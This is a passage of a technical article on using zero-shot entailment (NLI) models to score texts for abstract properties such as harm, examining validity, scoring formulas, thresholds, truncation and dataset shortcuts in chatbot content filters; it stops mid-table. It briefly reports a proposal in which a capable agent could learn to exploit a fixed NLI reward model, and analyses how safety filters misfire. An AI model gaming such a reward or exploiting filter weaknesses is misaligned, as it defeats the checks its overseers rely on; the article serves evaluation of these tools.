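# Zero-Shot Entailment Models as Measuring Instruments for Abstract Properties

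## Entailment models and what it means to measure with them

An entailment model is a language model that takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Computer scientists developed these models to study language understanding. Developers and social scientists now also use them as measuring instruments, to score texts for properties that nobody trained them to recognise. For example, a company that runs a customer chatbot may want to block harmful answers before users see them. Its software gives an entailment model each answer along with the sentence "This text is harmful". The model returns a number between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the answer if the number is above 0.5. The company only has to write the sentence and choose the threshold, without collecting examples of harmful answers or training a model.

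Ready-made tools work similarly. Protect AI's *Ban Topics Scanner*, part of a software package for screening chatbots, scores an answer against a list of topics. In the documentation's example, the banned topic is "violence" and the threshold is 0.5. The scanner returns the result as a "risk score", but the underlying number estimates whether a sentence follows from a text, and treating it as an estimate of risk requires evidence.

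### Natural language inference

Entailment models perform natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Two nurses carried the patient downstairs because the lift was broken" entails "The lift was not working" and contradicts "The patient walked downstairs alone." It is neutral towards "The patient had broken a leg", which is a natural guess but which the premise neither confirms nor rules out.

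The standard is looser than in formal logic. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone reading the premise would typically conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. Entailment also runs in only one direction, since a broken lift does not imply that nurses carried anybody. A hypothesis labelled "neutral" may still be true. The documentation for Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI*, a tool that checks chatbot answers against source documents, includes a demonstration with three source sentences about the sun. The tool is meant to reject the statement that Pluto is the farthest planet, because no source supports it, whether or not it is true.

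"This text is harmful" is an odd hypothesis by comparison. The sentences about the nurses and the lift describe the same scene as the premise, while a sentence about harm describes the premise itself as a piece of writing. Instructions for making a poison rarely mention that publishing them is dangerous, so both the reader and the model have to supply that knowledge.

### Labels as hypotheses

In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) turned NLI into a general method of classification. An ordinary classifier stores its labels as index numbers, so "class 3" means only what the training examples for class 3 have in common. Most earlier attempts to handle labels not seen in training covered only topics, and often gave the system labelled examples for some of the classes. Yin and colleagues proposed a stricter test, "label-fully-unseen", in which the system gets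 no labelled examples for any class and has to work from what the labels mean.

Their method imitates how a person sorts texts. The text is the premise, and the hypothesis is the label inserted into a template such as "this text is about ?", "this text expresses ?" or "the people there need ?". A model trained only on entailment then judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They trained a separate version of BERT, a language encoder from Google, on each of three entailment datasets, treating "neutral" as "not entailed", and also combined the three versions into an ensemble. The test covered ten topics, nine emotions and eleven kinds of emergency situation, with a "none" option for emotions and situations.

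| Task | Always choosing the largest class | BERT trained on Wikipedia categories | Entailment ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (accuracy, %) | 10.0 | 52.1 | 45.7 |
| Emotion (weighted F1, %) | 5.9 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| Situation (weighted F1, %) | 11.0 | 27.7 | 38.0 |

F1 combines the share of flagged items that belong to the class with the share of items in the class that the classifier flags. The results are far above the trivial baseline but still far from dependable. They also varied a good deal with the entailment data used for training, so two models with the same architecture and hypotheses were in effect different instruments. The model trained on a dataset called RTE scored 37.2 on situations, against 15.4 for the model trained on MNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs. On emotions, the RTE model scored 12.6 and the MNLI model scored 22.3.

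The results for single labels are the most relevant to abstract properties. The ensemble recognised "water", "shelter" and "food" well but did poorly on "evacuation", "infrastructure" and "regime change". Yin and colleagues attributed the failures to the "over-abstract meaning" of those labels, and suggested that the easy labels are common words which a system can match to the text. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a property such as harm or falsifiability, which has even fewer words of its own, should be harder still to recognise.

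Models have improved since 2019, partly because developers added classification data to the training, which makes it less clear what "never seen" means. Protect AI sensibly points users to the classifier's training dataset for an idea of which topics it can handle, but users of a strictly label-free method would not need this advice.

### Where people use the scores

Checking claims against sources is the use closest to the original task. Guardrails AI's tool splits an answer into chunks, finds the nearest passages in the source documents, and tests whether those passages support each chunk. For custom content guardrails, *CrossingGuard-NLI* (2025) takes a user's message as the premise and a rule written by the operator, such as "The prompt relates to legal", as the hypothesis. In political science, *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos,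 Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) uses an entailment model as one of three ways to detect which side a message takes. A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is to write human values down as a charter and rank an agent's possible behaviours by how well the charter supports a description of each. The resulting score would replace human feedback in the agent's training, though the proposal's author admits that a capable agent could learn to exploit the NLI model because the model stays fixed.

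Entailment models are appealing partly because they need relatively little computation. In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) described NLI as a "universal classification framework" and built two models for political texts, with 86 million and 304 million parameters. The smallest text-generating models that they considered accurate enough for the same work had 7 to 8 billion. Protect AI measured an average of about 22 milliseconds per scan on a GPU server with an optimised runtime. One model can also serve several purposes. According to Protect AI's release notes, its scanners for banned topics, factual consistency and refusals use the same zero-shot model. Only the input text changes between those uses, so if the three scores measure three different properties, the difference must come from the hypotheses.

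### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists have long had to defend scores for constructs, which are abstract properties, such as depression, that people have to infer from indicators. A clinic gives its patients a questionnaire about mood, sleep, appetite and concentration, adds up each patient's answers, and interprets the total as the severity of the patient's depression. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that interpretation. Because validity belongs to the interpretation rather than the questionnaire, the same questionnaire may work well for adults at a family practice and badly for patients in chemotherapy, who sleep and eat poorly for other reasons.

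Convergent evidence shows that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as a psychiatrist's interview. Discriminant evidence shows that it differs from measures of other constructs. If the totals correlate with a fatigue scale as strongly as with the psychiatrist's ratings, the clinic may be measuring fatigue. Content validity requires the questions to cover the whole construct, so a depression form that asked only about sleep would lack it. A score is reliable if it stays stable under changes that should not matter, such as rewording a question or repeating the form the next morning. Calibration applies when the clinic converts the score into a probability. If it tells a hundred patients that each has a 30 percent chance of being depressed, about thirty of them should be depressed.

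For the chatbot's filter, convergent evidence would be agreement between the score for "This text is harmful" and the judgment of careful human raters. Discriminant evidence would show that the score does not rise merely because an answer is rude or sad or mentions a gun. Content validity is harder to establish here than in the clinic, because a questionnaire spreads its construct over many items, while the filter has only one, and its word "harmful" has to cover malware, harassment and bad medical advice.

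A poor template can miss the construct altogether. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts 900 Reddit comments by whether they spread a piece of misinformation, correct it, or do neither. Its NLI baseline uses the template "This text is about" followed by the label. This template suits the task poorly because a comment that repeats a rumour and one that debunks it are about the same thing.

A reliable entailment model should give nearly the same score to "This text could hurt someone" as to "This text is harmful". *Long Live Fine-Tuning* notes that its NLI baseline is fully deterministic, so the same comment and labels always produce the same numbers, but a deterministic model can still score those two hypotheses differently. Burnham and colleagues say that an ideal NLI classifier would treat synonymous hypotheses alike, and they added paraphrases to their training data to bring their own models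 closer to that ideal.

*CrossingGuard-NLI* reports an error that bears on calibration. For the request "Can you put on some Andrew Hill for me?", which refers to a jazz pianist, the model correctly gave 99.8 percent to the hypothesis that the user wants to play music, but it also gave 71.0 percent to the incorrect hypothesis that the user wants to send a message or communicate with someone. One error cannot show that the model is badly calibrated, since a calibrated model would be wrong on about three in ten of the cases it scores at 71 percent. Testing this would require a large set of cases with scores near that value. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still have acted on the wrong match.

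### Why accuracy on one dataset is not enough

Developers usually defend a classifier by reporting its accuracy on a labelled test set. This is convergent evidence, but it is weak on its own because a classifier that measures a different property can also score well. Suppose a test set has 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 are harmful. Ninety of the harmful answers mention a weapon, and so do 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A rule that blocks every mention of a weapon gets 90 harmful and 855 harmless answers right. Its accuracy is 94.5 percent, compared with 90 percent for blocking nothing, but this doesn't show that the rule measures harm. On a homework site, the same rule would block essays on the Battle of Waterloo and allow dangerous diet advice.

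Real results support the same worry. Burnham and colleagues tested general-purpose NLI models on many political datasets. The models recognised topics well, but on one set of quote tweets, in which one person comments on another's post, the larger general model's answers correlated negatively with the correct ones. Quote tweets often contain two people's opinions, and the model has to attribute each opinion to the right person. Checking the model only on topics would not have revealed this problem.

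Zafeiropoulos and colleagues compared their methods on 736 hand-labelled Telegram messages. Zero-shot NLI and keyword matching both scored in the low to mid 60s, while a model they had trained on such messages reached 72.1 percent. The similar scores don't show whether the entailment model was only matching words, because methods with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. The distinction matters in a corpus where both camps use the same vocabulary of death and victims.

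The labels in a test set also reflect somebody's definition. Burnham and colleagues found that their models did much better than the others on hate speech, and suggested that this was probably because their models better fit the particular definitions in their source datasets. They also removed every document from their data on which the human label and GPT-4's label disagreed. That is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it means that high accuracy on the matching test set is little evidence of accuracy on contested cases, where the label depends most on how the abstract property is defined.

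In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, Chen (2025) used an NLI model with hypotheses such as "Supports Liberalism" and "Supports Authoritarianism" to score 1,800 answers from six chatbots, and concluded that all six lean liberal and authoritarian. Chen had first checked the model on only twelve paragraphs, three for each of four ideologies, each written to express its ideology unambiguously. The model scored nearly all of them above 0.95, which shows that it can distinguish clear statements of different ideologies. The chatbots, however, were recounting history and answering questions about places such as China, Russia and Ukraine, and the model may score an accurate account of an authoritarian government as support for it. The check included no neutral descriptions of such governments, which would have tested for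 this.

Anyone who means to act on an entailment score therefore has three questions to answer, each with its own evidence:

1. Does the score track the property it is named after, and not a neighbour such as topic or tone?
2. Does it survive a rewording of the hypothesis that leaves the meaning alone?
3. Can it be read as a probability?

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. The weapon rule could be stable under rewording and still measure the wrong thing. A score might also rank answers correctly from least to most harmful without its values matching how often the answers are harmful. A company could still use such a score, but it would have to choose a threshold by testing on its own labelled answers, because 0.5 would have no special meaning. Default thresholds also vary. Guardrails AI sets 0.5 for its filter on sensitive topics and 0.3 for its provenance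 check. The message-routing example in *CrossingGuard-NLI* treats anything above 0.7 as high confidence, which would include the score that the request for Andrew Hill received as a request to send a message.

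## How a label becomes a score

A threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 applies to a number that software computes in several steps, and the last step differs between programs. Given the same model, text and label, one program can return 0.12 and another 0.88. Both may have applied a standard formula correctly, but the formulas compute different quantities.

### From the label to three raw numbers

Many developers use Hugging Face's zero-shot pipeline to carry out these steps. The user supplies a text, a list of labels and, optionally, a template. The default template is "This example is {label}.", so the label "politics" becomes "This example is politics." The same template applies to every label in the list. In the forum thread *Zero shot classification pipeline customization*, a user with the labels "purchase" and "ok" could not find a template that suited "ok", so they called the model separately for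 each label.

The template is easy to forget. In another thread, *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a user scored the text "claude giroux played for the flyers" against the label "hockey". Running the model directly on the bare word gave 0.77, while the pipeline gave 0.10. Both used the same formula, but the pipeline had turned the word into "This example is hockey."

The pipeline then joins the text and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them. A model that processes both together is called a cross-encoder. It relies on self-attention, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) using information from the other tokens (Wankmüller, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis*). The word "harmful" therefore gets a different internal representation next to a bread recipe than next to instructions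 for making a bomb. Embedding models, a common alternative, convert the text and the label into vectors separately and then compare them. This takes less compute, because a cross-encoder has to process the whole text again for every label. One user in the second thread had 70,000 texts and 30 labels, which makes 2.1 million pairs, and expected the job to take about seven hours on a rented GPU.

For each pair, the model's last layer returns three numbers, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. These are logits, raw outputs that can take any positive or negative value.

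### Three formulas

Software next normalises the logits to numbers between 0 and 1. The three common formulas all use the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials, but they differ in which logits they include in the sum. Suppose the hypothesis "This text is harmful" gets logits of 1.0 for entailment (E), 3.0 for neutral (N) and −1.0 for contradiction (C), and a rival label, "This text is helpful", gets an entailment logit of 2.0.

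| Score | Formula | Result for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Three-class score | exp(E) / [exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C)] | 2.72 / 23.17 = 0.12 |
| No-neutral score | exp(E) / [exp(E) + exp(C)] | 2.72 / 3.09 = 0.88 |
| Rival-label score | exp(E₁) / [exp(E₁) + exp(E₂) + … + exp(Eₖ)] | 2.72 / 10.11 = 0.27 |

In the last formula, E₁ to Eₖ are the entailment logits of the k labels on the list.

The three-class score compares entailment with both neutral and contradiction. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) use this formula in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, but warn that its results are not calibrated probabilities. The no-neutral score estimates whether the text entails or contradicts the statement, on the assumption that it does one or the other. The rival-label score estimates which label on the list is right, on the assumption that exactly one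 is.

The pipeline computes the rival-label score by default, and the no-neutral score if the user allows several labels to be true at once. It also computes the no-neutral score when there is only one label, because a single label would always get a rival-label score of 1. This is why the user with the hockey example got the same 0.10 under both settings.

Developers who write their own code have to know the order in which a model returns its logits, because mixing them up would not cause an error message. Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, one of the most widely used models for this purpose, returns contradiction first and entailment last, and its page includes code that selects those two columns. Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* uses the reverse order. With the logits in the example, Facebook's code would give 0.12 on that model instead of 0.88, because it would treat contradiction as entailment.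 Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large* puts neutral last, so the same code would compare neutral with contradiction and give 0.98.

### When the text is silent about the property

In the example, the neutral logit is the largest, so the model assigns the most probability to the text leaving the question open. The no-neutral score ignores this and depends only on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits. If the neutral logit rose from 3 to 10, the no-neutral score would stay at 0.88, while the three-class score would fall to about 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter that uses the no-neutral score blocks every text for which entailment is more likely than contradiction, however unlikely both are.

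This matters because most texts a filter scores have nothing to do with the property being measured. Suppose a lunch menu gets logits of −2 for entailment, 5 for neutral and −4 for contradiction. Its three-class score is below 0.001, but its no-neutral score is again 0.88. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a user who scored labels independently complained that many scores were above 0.9. The pipeline's developer replied that this "will just happen sometimes", recommended rival labels wherever possible, and otherwise advised finding a threshold by trying examples. The developer attributed the problem to the difficulty of judging each label from its name alone. Dropping neutral probably also contributes.

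Keeping neutral can also cause errors, because a model may return a high neutral logit for a text that is dangerous but doesn't mention danger, such as instructions for making a poison. The three-class score would then be low, while the no-neutral score might catch the text. The developer can only find out which formula better separates harmful from harmless texts by testing them on labelled examples of both kinds, including many irrelevant ones.

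### How rival labels change a score

A rival-label score depends on labels that the user may have chosen for other reasons. In the example, "harmful" scores 0.27 against a rival with an entailment logit of 2.0, but with the same text and hypothesis it would score 0.95 against a rival with a logit of −2.0. Near-synonyms split the score between them. If "dangerous" were added to the original list with the same logit as "harmful", both would score 0.21.

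Real outputs show the same effect. Given the message "I have a problem with my iphone that needs to be resolved asap!!" and the labels "urgent", "not urgent", "phone", "tablet" and "computer", the pipeline with Facebook's model gives "urgent" only 0.504. The message is plainly urgent, but it is also about a phone, and "phone" scores 0.479. Removing a label leaves the ratios between the other scores unchanged, so without "phone" the score for "urgent" would be about 0.97.

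The ratios between scores in one list are therefore informative, but scores from different lists are not comparable. A researcher who scores last year's messages against four topics and this year's against six cannot conclude from lower scores that a topic has declined. The no-neutral score avoids this problem because a label gets the same score whether the user submits it alone or with a hundred others. On Facebook's page, the sentence "one day I will see the world" scores 0.99 for "travel" and 0.94 for "exploration" when the labels are independent. In a rival-label list, those two scores could add up to no more than 1.

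The formula also forces a choice when no label fits. Laurer writes in *bge-m3-zeroshot-v2.0* that this setting "forces the model to decide on only one class". In Protect AI's example, a filter bans the single topic "violence", which would get a no-neutral score from the pipeline. If an operator added "religion" under the default setting, both topics would get rival-label scores. Two scores that add up to 1 cannot both be below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would block practically every text, including those about neither topic.

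A catch-all label can help when none of the other labels fits a text. Guardrails AI's *On Topic Validation* uses "Other" as the main topic when no permitted topic is relevant, and by default sends a text to a larger language model when the classifier's score is below 0.5. If the labels compete for a shared total score, however, a longer list of topics will send more texts to the larger model even if the texts stay the same. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection*, a service that screens prompts sent to AI applications, lets customers define up to 20 topics and block prompts by score. Before adding a topic, a customer would need to know whether the scores for the existing topics will change.

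The rival-label score has a further weakness in theory. Three-class training teaches a model only the differences between the three logits for one text-hypothesis pair. Adding 1 to all three would change neither the three-class score nor the training error. Suppose the logits for "helpful" were 2, 4 and 0, each 1 higher than those for "harmful". Both hypotheses would have a three-class score of 0.12, but their rival-label scores would be 0.73 for "helpful" and 0.27 for "harmful". In practice, comparing entailment logits across labels works fairly well. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) chose the label with the highest entailment logit on 22 English datasets, and the best NLI model reached an average F1 of 0.60. The best reranker, a type of model built to sort search results by relevance, reached 0.72 but had many times more parameters. These figures measure how well a model picks the right label from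 several for the same text. A filter with one hypothesis and a fixed threshold needs scores that are comparable between texts, which the benchmark did not test.

### Models with two outputs

*Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2023) merged the neutral and contradiction labels, as Yin and colleagues had done, so its models choose between "entailment" and "not entailment". The training data combined about 885,000 ordinary NLI pairs with about 52,000 texts from 28 classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and spam. Each of these texts appeared twice, once with the hypothesis for its correct class and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. Including the NLI data, the 33 datasets covered 389 classes.

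Laurer and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar tasks by training 28 versions, each without one of the classification datasets, and evaluating each version on the dataset it had not seen. On average, the versions did 9.4 percent better than a model trained only on NLI data, though a few did worse. The smaller model lost accuracy on a set of financial news sentences with positive, negative and neutral sentiment, perhaps because most of the other sentiment data had only two classes, so it learned to choose "neutral" too rarely.

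The gain seems to come more from the extra data than from having two outputs. Aarab trained the same base models both ways on NLI data alone and found little overall difference. The best model's average F1 was 0.59 with two outputs and 0.60 with three. The choice still affects what a single score means. For a two-output model, the pipeline compares entailment with "not entailment", which covers both neutral and contradiction. A developer who replaces Facebook's model with one of Laurer's, and changes nothing else, goes from a score that ignores neutral to one that counts it against the label. The old threshold may no longer suit the new score. A low score also becomes harder to interpret, because it could now mean either that the text contradicts the hypothesis or that it is about something else.

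### Long texts and several hypotheses

Most of these models accept no more than 512 tokens, roughly a page. If the text is longer, the pipeline cuts off the end and keeps the hypothesis whole. It then returns the score with the full original text, so nothing in the result shows that the model received only the beginning. A harmful passage on the second page of an answer would have no effect on the score. In one collection of contracts that Schuster and colleagues used, the average document had about 2,400 tokens, so a model with this limit would process only about a fifth of it.

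Truncation does little damage when the important material comes first, as it often does in news. Some models have longer limits, including one from Laurer that accepts 8,192 tokens, but Laurer warns that longer inputs reduce accuracy. Schuster and colleagues likewise found that their model's accuracy dropped on premises of more than 400 tokens.

The alternative is to split the text into chunks, score each one, and combine the scores. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, did this to check whether summaries agree with their source documents. They paired every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. In their example, the third summary sentence has no support in the document:

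| Entailment score | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Taking the maximum of each column makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough. Laban and colleagues then averaged the three maxima, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the average would be 0.985. Schuster and colleagues also tried taking the lowest value, here 0.04, which in effect requires every summary sentence to pass. When the model received the whole document and the whole summary as a single pair, it returned 0.91. With a threshold of 0.5, only taking the lowest value would reject this summary. An unsupported sentence also lowers the average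 less in a longer summary. For example, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89.

For harm, the maximum score over chunks is the natural rule, because one dangerous paragraph makes the whole answer dangerous. But every additional chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 55 percent of harmless documents that have 40 chunks. Laban and colleagues recognised that their method was sensitive to extreme values, and built a second version that uses the whole distribution of scores for each summary sentence. It performed better than earlier methods, but they had to train it on 10,000 artificial examples, so it was no longer strictly zero-shot.

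Chunking also fails when the evidence is spread over several passages, none of which entails the hypothesis alone. Schuster and colleagues partly addressed this by joining the passages that most strongly supported or contradicted the hypothesis and running the model again on the combined text. This can help only if the relevant passages score high enough in the first round to be selected.

Similar rules apply to combining the scores of several hypotheses about one text. A user in *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification* wanted to detect articles about "sports OR politics OR science", and asked whether to write one combined label or add three separate scores. Adding is consistent with the rival-label formula, which treats the labels as mutually exclusive. No-neutral scores can add up to more than 1, as those for "travel" and "exploration" would, so taking the maximum is safer for them.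 An operator who replaces "harmful" with separate hypotheses for malware, harassment and bad medical advice could also take the maximum, but would have to set the threshold on the combined score, because each added hypothesis brings its own false alarms.

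## What the models learn from entailment training

The formulas in a zero-shot pipeline only rearrange logits. What the model learned from its training examples determines whether the entailment logit for "This text is harmful" rises with harm, and hardly any NLI examples have a hypothesis of that kind.

### Statements about the world and statements about the text

Crowd workers wrote most of the hypotheses in the large NLI datasets. For MNLI (also called MultiNLI), each worker read a line describing a situation or event and wrote three sentences. The instructions in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) asked for one sentence that was "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line", one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. SNLI, an earlier dataset, used image captions as premises. *Annotation Artifacts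 in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) quotes the example in the SNLI guidelines, which pairs "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." Both sentences are about the dogs, and nobody asked the workers whether the caption was rude or well argued. As Laurer and colleagues point out, the instructions did not ask for hypotheses about topic, emotion or toxicity, which users of zero-shot classification usually want.

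The hypothesis "This text is falsifiable" is about the text itself. "Every swan in Europe is white" is falsifiable, because one black swan there would refute it, but it is about swans and entails nothing about testing. An astrologer's claim that "my predictions are fully testable" entails something close to the hypothesis, even if none of the predictions is specific enough to test. A model that judged entailment perfectly could therefore score the astrologer's claim higher than the sentence about swans.

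Not every template has this problem. "The people there need water", one of the hypotheses that Yin and colleagues used, describes the world, and a report of a broken water main may well entail it. Even then, entailment can be stricter than classification. *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a request for a reservation "somewhere nearby for a party of 4". An MNLI-trained model gave the hypothesis "I want to book a restaurant" a score of only 0.012, but changing "restaurant" to "place" raised the score to 0.918. The low score was right for entailment, since the request never mentions food, but wrong for classification, because the correct label in that dataset was restaurant booking.

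For harm, the gap between content and property can reverse the order of the scores. A text can mention harmful advice, describe harm or do harm:

| Text | Relation to harm | What follows from its content |
|---|---|---|
| "The idea that drinking bleach cures infections is a dangerous myth." | Mentions harmful advice | Drinking bleach is dangerous |
| "Two children fell ill after drinking bleach." | Describes harm | Somebody came to harm |
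| "Drink a spoonful of bleach every morning to clear an infection." | Does harm if a reader follows it | Drinking bleach is good for you |

A filter should block only the last text, yet that is the only one that presents bleach as beneficial. A model with enough background knowledge could still get all three right, and the MNLI instructions allowed workers to use what they knew about the world. But ordinary NLI training contains few examples that would teach a model to use this knowledge to judge the text as advice.

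Philosophers of language call a related difference the use-mention distinction. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies the distinction to hate speech and misinformation, and warns that systems that miss it are more likely to classify replies to such material as harmful. Mentions are rarer than uses, so a random test set may contain too few of them to reveal the error.

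### Shortcuts in the training data

Workers who write many hypotheses develop habits, and a model can learn these habits instead of comparing the two texts. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label out of three for 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MNLI, while always giving the most common label would have scored about 35 percent. Workers had often written contradictions by adding a negation, entailed sentences by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal", and neutral sentences by adding a reason or purpose. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended it for every new one. Some cues predict the label perfectly, such as the phrase "nobody is", which appears only in examples labelled "contradiction"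 in the data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested full NLI models separately on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. The best model reached 93.4 percent on the first set and 72.7 percent on the second, so its overall SNLI accuracy of 86.5 percent was an overestimate of its ability to compare texts.

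Another shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI examples in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and did not in 261, so a model that treated overlap as entailment would rarely be wrong on such examples in training. To detect this shortcut, they built a test set called HANS from pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10 percent on the pairs without entailment, where guessing would score 50 percent. BERT got none right when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

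The two shortcuts would affect a filter differently. If the filter uses the same hypothesis for every text, a cue in that hypothesis should mainly push all the scores up or down, which a threshold chosen on labelled examples can largely correct. The cue is a bigger problem when the filter compares the scores of different hypotheses. "This text is not harmful" might score lower than "This text is harmful" on many harmless texts just because of the word "not". Word overlap varies from text to text, so it changes which texts the filter blocks. It would raise the score of a safety warning that contains the word "harmful" relative to dangerous instructions that do not.

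Negation in the premise could also affect the score. Of the 261 MNLI examples that go against the overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that models may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever this pattern appears. If so, a threat beginning "I am not joking" might score lower than the same threat without those words.

Recent work shows that the problem persists. Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on data written by GPT-4. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gave less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model answered confidently. The new model agreed with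 the hypothesis-only model on 45 percent of examples, down from 49.85 percent, and its accuracy barely changed, but it still did poorly on negation and numbers. The drop in agreement is hard to interpret, because even a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right, and Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 percent in one place and 45.8 percent in another. The new model also had only 14 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to the classifiers that people use.

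*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) examines changes that keep a sentence's meaning, such as replacing "man" with an emoji. If a model had learned what the sentence means, its output should not change. Developers have responded to the known defects partly by choosing their training data more carefully. Laurer and colleagues and Aarab both left out SNLI because of concerns about its quality.

### How much the training contributes

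Ma and colleagues asked whether entailment training was responsible for the success of zero-shot classification. They compared Yin and colleagues' three BERT models with a BERT that had no entailment training, using the original tasks plus news topics, film reviews and commands to a voice assistant.

This un-tuned BERT could still score pairs of texts because its original training included next-sentence prediction, which is deciding whether one passage follows another in a document. Ma and colleagues gave the model the text followed by a label sentence, such as "It is related with sports", and used its estimate of how likely the second was to follow the first as the score. They also tried putting the label sentence first.

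| System | Yahoo topics | Emotion | Situation | News topics | Film sentiment | Assistant commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Un-tuned BERT, text first | 50.6 | 16.5 | 25.8 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
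| Un-tuned BERT, label first | 53.1 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 |

Performance was measured by weighted F1 for emotion and situation and by accuracy for the other tasks. With the label first, BERT without fine-tuning beat all three entailment models on three tasks and tied with the best on news topics. Ma and colleagues suggest that BERT had already learned from next-sentence prediction to recognise whether two passages share a topic or tone, and that training on limited NLI data may weaken this ability. Entailment training helped only with emotions and situations, the more abstract tasks, where every system did badly.

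Entailment training did have one advantage for filters, which have to leave most texts unflagged. On the situation task, un-tuned BERT accepted between six and eight of the twelve labels for an average text, while the models trained on RTE and MNLI accepted about one, which is close to the correct number. Un-tuned BERT judges whether a label could plausibly come next, which is a much weaker condition than whether it follows from the text. However, the FEVER-trained model accepted as many labels as un-tuned BERT, so entailment training does not guarantee that a model will be this selective.

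The results also varied between training runs. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI five times with different random seeds and settings. Accuracy on MNLI's development data stayed between 90.0 and 90.8 percent, but accuracy ranged from 26.9 to 50.2 percent on Yahoo topics and from 50.0 to 77.7 percent on news topics. A developer could not have told the best topic classifier from the worst by looking only at the NLI results. Using labelled topic data from classes outside the test to choose among training checkpoints made the results steadier, but the zero-shot method is appealing partly because it doesn't require labelled data for the task.

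To test how much the models relied on individual words, Ma and colleagues shuffled the words of each input. The MNLI model's accuracy rose slightly on both topic tasks and fell by 6.4 points on film reviews. Ignoring word order matters little for topics, since a shuffled football report is still recognisably about football. But a model that ignores word order cannot measure a property that depends on who did what to whom, or on whether the writer endorses a claim. Single words could also mislead the models. For the command "rate current essay a zero", the FEVER-trained model gave "I want to rate a book" a score of 0.140, but with "five" in place of "zero" the score was 0.758. In FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, 407 examples containing "zero" are labelled as refuted by the evidence, and only 122 have the opposite label.

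If shortcuts caused the poor classification, removing them should have helped. Ma and colleagues tried adding grammatically altered examples, giving less weight to examples that could be solved by word overlap alone, and training the model together with an overlap-only model so that it would learn what overlap could not explain. These methods raised accuracy on HANS from 53.0 percent to between 64.5 and 67.3 percent, but accuracy fell on both topic tasks and on assistant commands. It rose by 1 to 6 points on film reviews, and it also rose on situations, though from a very low base. The models improved at entailment but not at classification in general, which suggests that the mismatch between the two tasks is a separate problem.

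### Comparison with other kinds of model

Ma and colleagues worked with one small model from 2018. Aarab's benchmark, BTZSC, covers 38 models. Its main measure is macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. The best model of each kind scored as follows:

| Kind of model | Parameters | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-tuned encoder | 340 million | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
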